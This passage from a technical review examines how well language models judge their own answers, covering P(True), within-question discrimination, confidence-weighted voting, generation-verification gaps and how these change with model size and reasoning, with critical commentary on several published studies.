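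However, the difference in gain overstates the effect of authorship. The gain can't be larger than the author's error rate, so a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. A strong model judging itself has little room for improvement, while the models it judges in other families are weaker on average and have more. Their mistakes may also be easier to spot, which is the same problem as in the 2022 cross-evaluation.

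Some models may also have checked their work already, which would leave less for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Post-training for reasoning made the Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers, but improved their judgment of answers from other model families.

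*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes the strongest claim for outside judges, that a model "cannot adjudicate its own candidates". When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote several answers to each question, a consensus of models from other families chose the right one more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 did, on all seven benchmarks. But combining several opinions usually helps, so comparing a panel with a single judge doesn't show whether one outside model of equal ability would have done better than DeepSeek-V3.2.

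## Can the score pick the correct answer from samples of one question?

P(True) picks the correct answer only a little better than chance. When a model has written one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, P(True) is higher for the correct one about 62% of the time. Using the score can improve a vote among the samples, but the answer with the highest score is correct less often than the answer with the most votes.

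### Why AUROC over a whole dataset doesn't settle it

In the easy/hard example from Taubenfeld and colleagues, every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05, matching the model's accuracy on each kind. Suppose half the questions are easy. Then 95% of correct answers come from easy questions, and 95% of incorrect answers come from hard ones. If a random correct answer is paired with a random incorrect one, the correct answer scores higher in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs. Another 9.5% are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is 0.95. Yet the score can't be used to choose among samples of one question, because they all get the same score.

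AUROC is computed from pairs of one correct and one incorrect sample, and nearly all of these pairs come from different questions. If a dataset has Q questions with the same number of samples each, at most 1/Q of the pairs come from the same question. With 1,000 questions, improving the ranking within every question from chance to perfect would add at most 0.0005 to AUROC if the comparisons between questions stayed the same.

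Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in 2026 with a different score, token certainty, which reflects how strongly a model favors its top choice for each token as it writes. They tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, 99% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers came from different questions. The correct answer had the higher certainty in 80.1% of those pairs, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Because so few pairs came from the same question, their lower figure barely affected the AUROC over all pairs, which was 0.799.

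### Counting only pairs from the same question

Within-question discrimination (WQD) leaves out the pairs from different questions. For each question q, let R⁺ be the set of correct samples and R⁻ the set of incorrect ones, and let c be the confidence score. Taubenfeld and colleagues define

WQD = (1/N) Σ_q Σ_(a in R⁺) Σ_(b in R⁻) [c(a) > c(b)],

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and N is the total number of such pairs. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute no pairs. The measure also gives more weight to questions with mixed results. With 30 samples, a question with 15 correct answers contributes 225 pairs, and a question with 29 correct answers contributes 29.

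The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a failure. The score in the easy/hard example therefore has a WQD of 0, although using it to choose between two answers would be no worse than tossing a coin. Coarse scores, such as a written 0 or 1, produce many ties, which lowers their WQD.

The researchers' program seems not to have applied the formula literally, given the published figure of 52.2% for the written digit. Suppose a model writes 1 for a share x of its correct answers and a share y of its incorrect ones. Under the strict formula, WQD is x(1 − y), so to reach 52.2%, x would have to exceed y by about 45 percentage points, for example 72% against 28%. The digit would then separate correct from incorrect answers much better than P(True) does, which is implausible because both come from the same prompt. If ties count half, WQD is ½ + (x − y)/2, and 52.2% means a gap of only about 4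 points. Counting ties as half fits the rest of the results much better.

### What nine models achieved

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. They used questions from four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and Big-Bench-Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks). Each model answered each question 30 times, and the researchers computed four confidence scores for every response. The table gives averages over all models and benchmarks. The last two columns show how much each score improved a vote among ten samples.

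| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | WQD | Samples saved | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Written 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% | 1.1% |

The written digit was the best calibrated score but the least useful for choosing among samples. This contrast probably arises because the researchers measured ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling. If a model writes 1 for almost every answer, temperature scaling can move that value close to the model's accuracy, making it much like the constant scores described earlier.

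The four scores rank in the same order by WQD as by usefulness in voting. The researchers call this perfect prediction, but there are only four scores, and two of them saved nearly the same share of samples (30% and 31%).

The WQD of P(True) was above 50% in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It ranged from 53.5% for Qwen2.5-72B on Big-Bench-Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. For Gemma2-9B on MATH, the larger the gap between the scores of a correct and an incorrect answer, the more likely the correct answer was to have the higher score.

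Two doctoral students also read 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions to see what separates high-scoring from low-scoring ones. They didn't see the scores or the correct answers, and they noted any flaw in the reasoning that made them doubt the conclusion. They found flaws in 67% of the relatively low-confidence responses and 33% of the relatively high-confidence ones. Calculations were unfinished in 22% of the low-confidence responses and 2% of the high-confidence ones, and the model's solution matched none of the options in 38% and 13%, respectively. Hesitation between several candidates was slightly more common in high-confidence responses (16% against 11%), so the score doesn't just reflect how sure the text sounds. All 90 responses came from questions where the weighted and unweighted votes disagreed, so these percentages don't describe typical responses.

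### From pairs of answers to accuracy

A WQD of 62.3% translates into a modest gain in accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question twice, each answer is correct with probability p, and the program keeps the answer with the higher score. Both answers are correct with probability p², and then the choice doesn't matter. One is correct and the other isn't with probability 2p(1 − p), and the program then picks the correct one with probability W, the WQD with ties counted as half. The accuracy of the selected answer is therefore

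p² + 2p(1 − p)W.

With p = 0.5 and W = 0.623, this gives 56%. Choosing at random gives 50%, and a perfect judge would reach only 75%, because both answers are wrong a quarter of the time.

The gain over a random choice is 2p(1 − p)(W − ½), which shrinks as p moves away from one half. If half the questions have p = 0.95 and the other half have p = 0.05, random choice is still right 50% of the time, but the score adds only about 1.2 percentage points, while a perfect judge would add 4.75. If W is 0.623 for every question, the score gives about a quarter of a perfect judge's gain for any mixture of questions.

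This explains why a useful score can have a small effect on benchmark accuracy. Models tend to get many questions right or wrong nearly every time, and the score can't help when the samples are all correct or all wrong.

More samples increase the gain from choosing the highest score, but they usually help a vote more. Take a question where each sample is correct half the time and otherwise gives one of five wrong answers with equal probability. A vote over ten samples picks the correct answer about 89% of the time, because the wrong answers divide their votes. Choosing the sample with the highest score is right only about two thirds of the time. (This assumes a WQD of 62.3%, with the scores of correct and incorrect answers following normal curves of equal width.)

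In experiments with ten samples, choosing the answer with the highest P(True) was 4.5% less accurate, in relative terms, than a majority vote. It only matched the accuracy of a majority vote over 5.4 samples. Choosing by P(True) would make more sense when the most common answer is wrong, provided the correct answer is among the samples and has a higher score.

### Weighting the votes

Taubenfeld and colleagues combined both sources of information in a weighted vote, which they call confidence-informed self-consistency. Sample i, with score cᵢ, gets the weight

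wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T),

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. The number T controls how much the scores matter. If T is very large, all samples have nearly equal weight and the method becomes an ordinary vote. If T is very small, the sample with the highest score decides the result alone.

Suppose three samples give answer A, each with a score of 0.6, and two give answer B, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Adding the raw scores gives 1.8 for A and 1.7 for B, so A wins. Weighting the samples by a softmax over their scores, with temperature T = 0.1, gives A a total weight of about 0.10 and B about 0.90, so B wins.

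With ten samples, the weighted vote was as accurate as an ordinary vote with 18.6 samples, which is the 46% saving in the table. With five samples, the saving was 41%. When an ordinary vote needed more than the 30 available samples to match the weighted vote's accuracy, the researchers counted it as needing 31, so the true saving may be larger.

The gain in accuracy at the same number of samples was much smaller, at a relative 1.1% for ten samples. If an ordinary vote gets 70% of the questions right, the weighted vote gets about 70.8%. Even a slight gain in accuracy can save many samples, because extra votes improve accuracy very slowly after the first few. On GSM8K, for example, the weighted vote saved 53% of the samples but improved accuracy by only 0.6%. On MATH, it saved 34% and improved accuracy by 2.0%.

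Much of the benefit came from close votes. Using the scores only to break ties saved 28% of the samples and improved accuracy by 0.7%. The researchers tuned T separately for each model on 10% of the questions, which requires knowing the correct answers to those questions. With T = 1 instead, the saving fell from 46% to 30%. P(True) scores tend to be close together, so T must be low for their differences to affect the vote.

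A vote weighted by a score can pick a wrong answer even if the score ranks every correct sample above every incorrect one. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five samples, four of which share a wrong answer. If the correct sample has weight 2 and the others have weight 1 each, the ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer wins 4 to 2.

### Can models beat a random choice among their own answers?

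A year earlier, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had argued more pessimistically that language models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing an answer. If so, models could hardly improve by relying on their own judgment.

They sampled four candidate answers per question at temperature 0.7, showed all four to the same model and asked it to give the number of the best one. Their main measure is the difference in performance between the chosen answer and one picked at random from the same four. A random pick is as good on average as a single new sample, so this comparison tests whether choosing improves on sampling once. A judge with a WQD of 50%, as defined earlier, would have a difference of zero.

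They tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4-turbo, on GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended instructions for which GPT-4 graded the responses. They didn't test GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, which left 55 comparisons. The chosen answers were significantly better than randomly picked ones in only two of the 55, both on TriviaQA, where Llama 2 70B gained 3.2 percentage points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1.

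On TruthfulQA, choosing raised GPT-4-turbo's score from 77.4% to 79.1%. With 817 questions, this gave a p-value of 0.09, so the test didn't reject the null hypothesis that choosing is no better than picking at random. This doesn't show that the model can't choose better than chance, because a small real advantage can easily miss significance.

Some models seem to have had a small advantage. Of the 55 differences, 28 were positive, 25 negative and two zero. The researchers point out that four of the strongest models (the two Llama 3 70B models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) had positive differences on nearly every task. Of their 15 differences, 14 were positive. If each sign were an independent coin toss, at least 14 of 15 would be positive about once in 2,000 tries. This calculation overstates the evidence, because these models stand out partly for having positive results and the tests share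 questions, but some ability still seems a more natural explanation than none.

Some of the published p-values also look too high. Choosing answers by score improved Llama 2 13B's accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.4 points, or about 250 of the 17,944 questions. The significance test, McNemar's test, considers only questions where one of the two answers is correct and the other is wrong. The p-value would be highest if every question were like this, and even then it would be about 0.03, but the published value is 0.07. The tests may have used fewer questions than the paper states, or a different calculation. This makes the count of 54 non-significant results less reliable.

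### Are the two studies compatible?

On the three tasks scored by accuracy, choosing among four candidates improved the four strong models' results by an average of 0.8 points. In the earlier example with p = 0.95 and p = 0.05, the gain is 1.2 points with two candidates and, under the same normal-curve assumption, about 2 points with four. A WQD near 62% could therefore produce a gain of only 0.8 points if the four candidates were usually all right or all wrong. The sampling temperature of 0.7 makes that more likely because it reduces variation among the answers. If the candidates differed more often, the models must have been worse at choosing than a WQD of 62% implies.

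The Llama 2 chat models are harder to reconcile with a WQD above 50%. On GSM8K, the answers they chose were 2.8 to 5.9 points less accurate than randomly chosen ones. Some of that loss came from invalid outputs, because when a model failed to return a usable number, the researchers scored it as if it had chosen its worst candidate. Llama 2 13B Chat failed in this way in 13.1% of the GSM8K cases, and its randomly chosen answers were right 28.3% of the time. If those cases were typical, the scoring rule can account for at most 3.7 of the 5.5 points that this model lost.

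These models also judged answers differently from P(True), which gives a probability for one answer at a time. They had to compare four answers in one long prompt and write a number. A model that favored a particular position in the list would do no better than random. Jiang and colleagues found similar average results when they reordered the candidates, but this doesn't rule out a position preference, because the correct answers are in random positions anyway.

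They also asked two Llama 2 chat models to score each candidate separately. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 17.5% and the 70-billion-parameter model 37.9%, both below the accuracy of random candidates (20.4% and 42.5%). These were written scores rather than token probabilities, so they may have had the same problem with ties as the written digit. The experiment makes the long prompt a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't test P(True).

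Another experiment suggests that the difficulty depends on the quality of the wrong answers. When the researchers replaced wrong TriviaQA candidates with correct answers to unrelated questions, the models picked the right answer much more often than chance. This shows that they could handle the format, at least with easy alternatives. They had more trouble rejecting their own mistakes, as one would expect if a model samples mistakes it finds plausible.

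The two studies also set different standards for success. The 2024 study required a significant improvement in each test, and the tests had between 160 and 17,944 questions. The study of weighted voting pooled about 150,000 combinations of model and question, enough to measure an average improvement in accuracy of 1.03% (95% interval 0.96% to 1.10%). That improvement is real, but most of the smaller tests could not detect one of that size. Neither study supports the idea that a model can reliably find its best answer just by looking through its samples.

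### Ranking a thousand answers

P(True) can also rank answers better than the model's own probability of generating them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 1,700 factual questions on people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. The researchers drew 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1 from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the correct answer if it was missing from the samples. A larger model from another family compared the answers with the correct one.

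For each question, they measured the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. This measure is close to WQD, but it counts each distinct answer once, however often the model gave it, and weights every question equally. Ties count as failures here too.

P(True) ranked the answers better than their likelihood did in all 12 combinations of model and question type, whether or not the likelihood was adjusted for length. If a model were consistent, the two rankings would largely agree, apart from effects such as probability being split among paraphrases. The advantage of P(True) is therefore some evidence that judging an answer draws on information that the model doesn't use well when generating one.

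One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores. The probe in the last column is a simple classifier that the researchers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
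| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs correctly, while likelihood ranks three correctly. But "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" have the same P(True) score, so a program choosing the highest P(True) would have to pick between a right and a wrong answer at random. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, even though its scores are all below 0.5.

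The probe also beat P(True) in all 12 combinations, by a relative margin that averaged 40% overall, 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as hidden knowledge, meaning that the models contain information about the facts that isn't reflected in their output probabilities. However, the comparison favors the probe because it was trained on 2,000 labeled questions of the same four types, while P(True) had no training. Training the model to give better verdicts might narrow the gap.

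Better ranking improved the selected answers only slightly. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models. The paper has no corresponding number for selection by P(True).

| Method of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| One sample at random | 13.3% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest likelihood | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
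| A correct answer whenever one appears | 44.3% |

Choosing by the probe was only 1.7 points better than taking the most frequent answer. The probe succeeds only if it ranks the correct answer above every wrong answer in a very large set, which is much harder than ranking it higher in most pairs. No selection method could exceed 44.3% accuracy, because all 1,000 samples were wrong on the remaining questions. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. On those additional questions, the probe could identify the correct answer, but the model had never produced it.

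### Within-question ranking in reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well a score from generation alone can rank answers in newer models that reason before answering. Their best version of token certainty averages the gap between the logits of the most probable and twentieth most probable tokens over the whole response. It had a within-question AUROC of 0.615, with ties counted as half and each question weighted equally. Weighting questions by their number of pairs, as WQD does, gave the 0.583 reported earlier.

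The results ranged from 0.674 for Qwen3-8B to 0.529, which is close to guessing, for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Using only the tokens of the final answer raised the average to 0.633. These figures show that the gap between comparing questions and comparing answers persists in reasoning models, but not how P(True) would perform on the same responses.

The researchers also tried a weighted vote over 256 responses per question. They ranked the responses by the certainty of their last 500 tokens and gave higher-ranked responses more weight. Average accuracy rose from 78.71% with an ordinary vote to 79.71%. Accuracy improved for four of the five models and fell for GPT-OSS-20B, from 84.98% to 84.94%.

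## Do larger and newer models judge their own answers better?

Within a model family, larger models are usually better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. The improvement is less regular than it appears in some published trends, because several common measures also rise when a model gets more questions right.

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. They plotted AUROC by size but did not give the values. Samples with a self-evaluation probability above 0.5 were considerably more accurate than samples overall, and the difference grew with model size. They inferred from this that verification improves faster than generation.

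However, the entropy of a model's answers became a worse predictor of whether it could solve a HumanEval problem as models grew, as measured by AUROC. Larger models wrote more varied correct programs, which made them look uncertain.

### A wider gap without better judgment

The accuracy of answers above a threshold depends on how many answers were correct to begin with. Suppose every model in a series gives a score above 0.5 to 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, AUROC is 0.83 for every model. With an overall accuracy of p, the accuracy above the threshold is

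0.8p / [0.8p + 0.3(1 − p)].

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy above 0.5 | Difference | Relative reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 points | 8% |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 25% |
| 40% | 64% | 24 points | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 60% |

The difference more than triples between the first and third rows, although the models are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The smallest models in the 2022 study got almost nothing right on arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval, so the difference on those tasks could have grown with model size even if larger models were no better at judging their answers.

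Comparing odds instead of percentages removes this effect. In every row, the odds of being correct are about 2.7 times (0.8/0.3) as high above the threshold as they are overall. But this ratio still depends on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Suppose a new prompt lowers all the scores, so only half the correct answers and about 9% of the incorrect ones exceed 0.5. For the model with 40% accuracy, accuracy above the threshold rises from 64% to 79%, while AUROC stays at 0.83.

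*DRIFT* (2026) trains a detector on the internal activations of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, AUROC was about the same for all three sizes. AURAC, which averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more and more of the least confident ones, improved with size. The paper treats this as evidence of a stronger detection signal, but AURAC also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, which may explain the WebQuestions result. On MMLU-Pro both measures improved with size, which is better evidence of a stronger signal.

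Brier scores distort the comparison in the other direction. In the 2022 study, they did not improve with size on arithmetic, GSM8k or HumanEval, where the small models were nearly always wrong. Dividing each Brier score by the baseline p(1 − p) and subtracting the result from 1 corrects for this distortion. In the earlier example, this gives the small model 0 and the larger one 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4.

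### What a fair comparison holds constant

When each model judges its own samples, both the judge and the answers differ between models. In the 2022 cross-evaluation, larger models' samples were harder to judge, so comparing models by AUROC on their own samples understates how much better the larger ones are at judging. To measure the effect of size on judging alone, models of every size would have to score the same answers, with the same prompt, labels and grading. The models should also come from one family, because differences in training may otherwise look like effects of size.

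To know how far to trust a model's verdicts on its own answers, a user needs results measured on those answers. For this purpose, AUROC is a better measure than accuracy above a threshold, and WQD also controls for differences in difficulty between questions.

Another problem with the claim that verification improves *faster* than generation is that the two are not measured in a common unit. If accuracy rises from 20% to 40% and AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.80, we can't tell from these figures which ability improved more. The 2022 results support the weaker claim that judgment improves with model size even as the answers get harder to judge.

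### Verification and pretraining compute

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this question with pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They drew 128 answers per question at temperature 0.7, had each model check its own answers, and kept those that passed. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. One of their checks uses the probability of "Correct" normalized against "Incorrect", which is P(True) with different labels. In the others, the model reasons before writing a yes/no verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or it compares answers in pairs.

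On mathematics problems, the gap showed no clear trend with pretraining compute. The researchers therefore also calculated a relative gap. It divides the gain on each question by the model's error rate on that question, because accurate models have less room to gain. With the reasoned score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with compute, and the researchers conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of compute.

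But the relative gap also rises with accuracy when judgment stays the same. The relative gap is the same quantity as the relative reduction in errors in the table above, which rises from 8% to 60% while AUROC stays fixed. The table uses overall accuracy, but the same formula applies to each question separately. Since models trained with more compute generally solve more problems, a rising relative gap doesn't by itself show that they are better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

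The next table gives the absolute gaps for Qwen2 models, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers kept only answers that passed both the probability check and the 1-to-10 check.

| Model size | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoned yes/no | Reasoned 1 to 10 | Probability and 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.39 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 3.01 |
| 1.5B | 5.27 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 7.68 |
| 7B | 4.66 | 2.36 | 1.97 | 4.96 |
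| 72B | 2.38 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 3.13 |

The P(True) check helped the 1.5B model most and the 72B model least, perhaps because the largest model had fewer errors to remove. Some versions of the check either didn't help or made results worse for Qwen1.5 14B, Qwen1.5 32B and Llama 3 8B.

Their cross-verification experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. When one model wrote all the answers and only the judge changed, larger judges produced larger gaps. Overall accuracy was fixed, so it can't explain that trend. The gap shrank when the judge stayed the same and the model writing the answers got larger. Both trends held in the two families tested, Llama 2 and Qwen2.

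Larger size did not make checking more useful on every task. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 14% for the 1.5B Qwen2 model to 41% for the 72B model, but checking never added a full percentage point. On 4-by-4 sudoku, checking added almost nothing for the three smaller Qwen2 models but raised the 72B model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. In theory, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but the smaller models could not take advantage of this.

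### Recognizing a fact before producing it

Song and colleagues explain the result on Natural Questions by arguing that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so checking adds little. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre found in *The Future of Facts* (2026) that learning is more gradual. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open-weight models on paraphrases of them. The models were two sizes from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

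All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. Generation usually caught up with further training, although in the smallest Phi model it lagged throughout. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much sooner than the ability to verify them, and the larger models retained more of their ability to verify.

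The two studies are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct answer, whereas filtering can only choose among answers the model has generated. Filtering can't help if the model never generates the correct answer, even if it would recognize it.

After the researchers trained the models on a new version of a fact, the models generated only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify them. A model may therefore assign a high P(True) to an outdated answer.

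### Open-weight families and GPT-4.1

In the results from Cao and colleagues given earlier, the AUROC of plain P(True) rose with size in recent open-weight models. On both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 gained nearly 0.06 between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 gained about 0.05 between 12 and 27 billion. But model family mattered more than size, as Gemma-3-27B did worse on TriviaQA than the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

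Newer models did not always do better. Qwen3-14B beat Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets, but Qwen3-30B-A3B scored slightly below Qwen2.5-32B. The last two models are not quite evenly matched, because the Qwen3 model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

Calibration can also appear to improve with size just because accuracy does. In Xie and colleagues' results, Gemma 3's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.18 lower at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion, but accuracy was higher by about as much, which could explain the entire improvement.

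*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives P(True) results for answers from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the smallest of which is nano. The table shows AUROC.

| Author of the answers | CS_QA (commonsense) | Natural Questions | SciQ (science) | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.626 | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.697 | 0.703 | 0.837 | 0.640 |
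| GPT-4.1 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.895 | 0.632 |

AUROC rose by more than 0.11 on the commonsense and science questions but did not improve on the other two sets. These figures measure self-evaluation only if the same model wrote and judged the answers. Either way, they show that errors aren't necessarily easier to detect when a more capable model writes the answers.

### Confidence in reasoning models

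Models that reason at length before answering need separate treatment, because their reasoning may already include checks and rejected alternatives. In March 2026, Del and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They compared verbalized confidence, agreement among samples, and the average of the two on 17 tasks, but did not measure P(True). They drew ten samples per question and repeatedly selected up to eight of them to simulate drawing fewer samples. The table gives mean AUROC.

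| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining sample agreement with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. One reason is that two samples can only agree or disagree, so many questions get the same agreement score, and stated confidence breaks these ties.

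The true gain in mathematics is probably smaller than the measured average of 12.9 points over three tasks. One of those tasks, the AIME competition, has only 60 questions, and its AUROC rose by 23 points. The other two gained about 8 points on average, closer to the 6.4 points in the other subject areas.

Model size seems to help here too, although the evidence compares models from different families. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes a score based on how often a model hedges and checks its work in its reasoning. The score's AUROC rose from 0.775 for Qwen3-4B to 0.841 for GPT-OSS-120B. Verbalized confidence also generally improved with size, while a sampling-based score improved less steadily.

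### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence much more informative. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model had to use a fixed number of reasoning tokens before it stated an answer and a confidence. If it finished early, the program added "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten answers written without reasoning, which together used about 200 tokens.

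| Questions | No reasoning: accuracy / AUROC | 200 tokens: accuracy / AUROC | Semantic entropy: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 0.88 |
| Fact retrieval | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.27 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.25 / 0.86 |

The fact-retrieval result is the most informative because reasoning hardly changed accuracy there but raised AUROC by 0.18. A separate model that read only the reasoning could reconstruct similar confidence levels. Podolak and Verma conclude that the stated percentage mostly summarizes the alternatives that came up during reasoning, and that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty.

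The second part of that conclusion is too strong. The experiment tested written percentages, which can lose information that token probabilities preserve. Several models have reached an AUROC above 0.8 on TriviaQA with plain P(True) and no reasoning. The experiment also can't separate the effect of reasoning on the verdict from its effect on the answer, because the reasoning came before both the answer and the confidence.

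Del and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a second round of reasoning. In one test, they told the model to check the steps in its finished reasoning and answer before stating a confidence. AUROC was 0.738 in mathematics, 0.764 in science and 0.715 in the humanities, compared with 0.732, 0.772 and 0.700 when the model gave a confidence along with its original answer. The second round therefore added little for models that had already reasoned about the question.

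The Qwen2 results above compare verdicts on fixed answers, using models without special training in reasoning. The one-token probability produced larger gains than either reasoned check at the three smaller sizes and about the same gain at 72B. However, Song and colleagues used only one reasoned verdict per answer. Averaging several would give a finer score and might help.

### Training on answers that pass the model's own check

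Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the GSM8K answers that each model had judged correct in a yes/no check with reasoning, then repeated the process. Accuracy rose, but the gap between checked and unchecked answers shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. With the P(True) check, which they tried on the 7B model, the gap shrank almost to zero in one round.

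The earlier account of a consistent model suggests why. Once training has made the generator favor the answers the judge prefers, choosing among samples by the judge's score adds nothing. The model can still be wrong, however. After several rounds of training, it was less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, possibly because it had rejected rare but correct answers.

Training models on labeled examples to judge their answers has worked better for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, as in the supervised training by Xie and colleagues. Training models to reason doesn't always help, and it made the Qwen models tested by Lu and colleagues accept more of their own wrong answers.

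### The strongest commercial systems

Researchers often cannot get token probabilities from the strongest commercial systems, so they have to rely on written verdicts or repeated sampling. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven such scores on TriviaQA. The best AUROC was 0.88 for Qwen3-30B but 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, so being newer or larger did not guarantee a better result.

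Davidson and colleagues tested written verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. When the researchers supplied a score, the model accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

Smaller versions of both systems had a wider gap between verification and generation. Compared with the larger versions, they were worse mainly at rejecting false statements and less so at accepting true ones, so a "True" from a small model is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. GPT-5.4 Nano declined to answer most questions about the less widely reported facts, but it was less cautious when asked to verify an answer.

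More reasoning effort made little difference to overall verification accuracy. It made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, and made the Gemini models less biased toward accepting statements.

These tests used facts that the researchers supplied, not the systems' own answers, and did not measure P(True). If GPT-5.4 judged its own basketball scores equally well, 87% of those it accepted would be correct, compared with 50% of all its answers. The real figure is probably lower, because a model tends to rate its own wrong guesses as more plausible than errors someone else introduced.

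## On which tasks does the score work, and where do cheaper signals do better?

P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones best on short factual questions and school science, if the model is fairly good at the task. On questions built around common misconceptions, the likelihood of the answer was a better guide than P(True) for all five models in one comparison, and it needs no second prompt. On questions about tables, comparing several sampled answers worked much better than asking the model to judge its answer, though it takes more computation.

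Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found P(True) useful on all five tasks, but they gave exact AUROC values by task only for P(IK), the trained prediction of whether the model will answer a question correctly. After training on TriviaQA, Lambada, arithmetic and Python functions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.987 on arithmetic and between 0.853 and 0.881 on the other three. On GSM8K, which they left out of training, its AUROC was 0.752.

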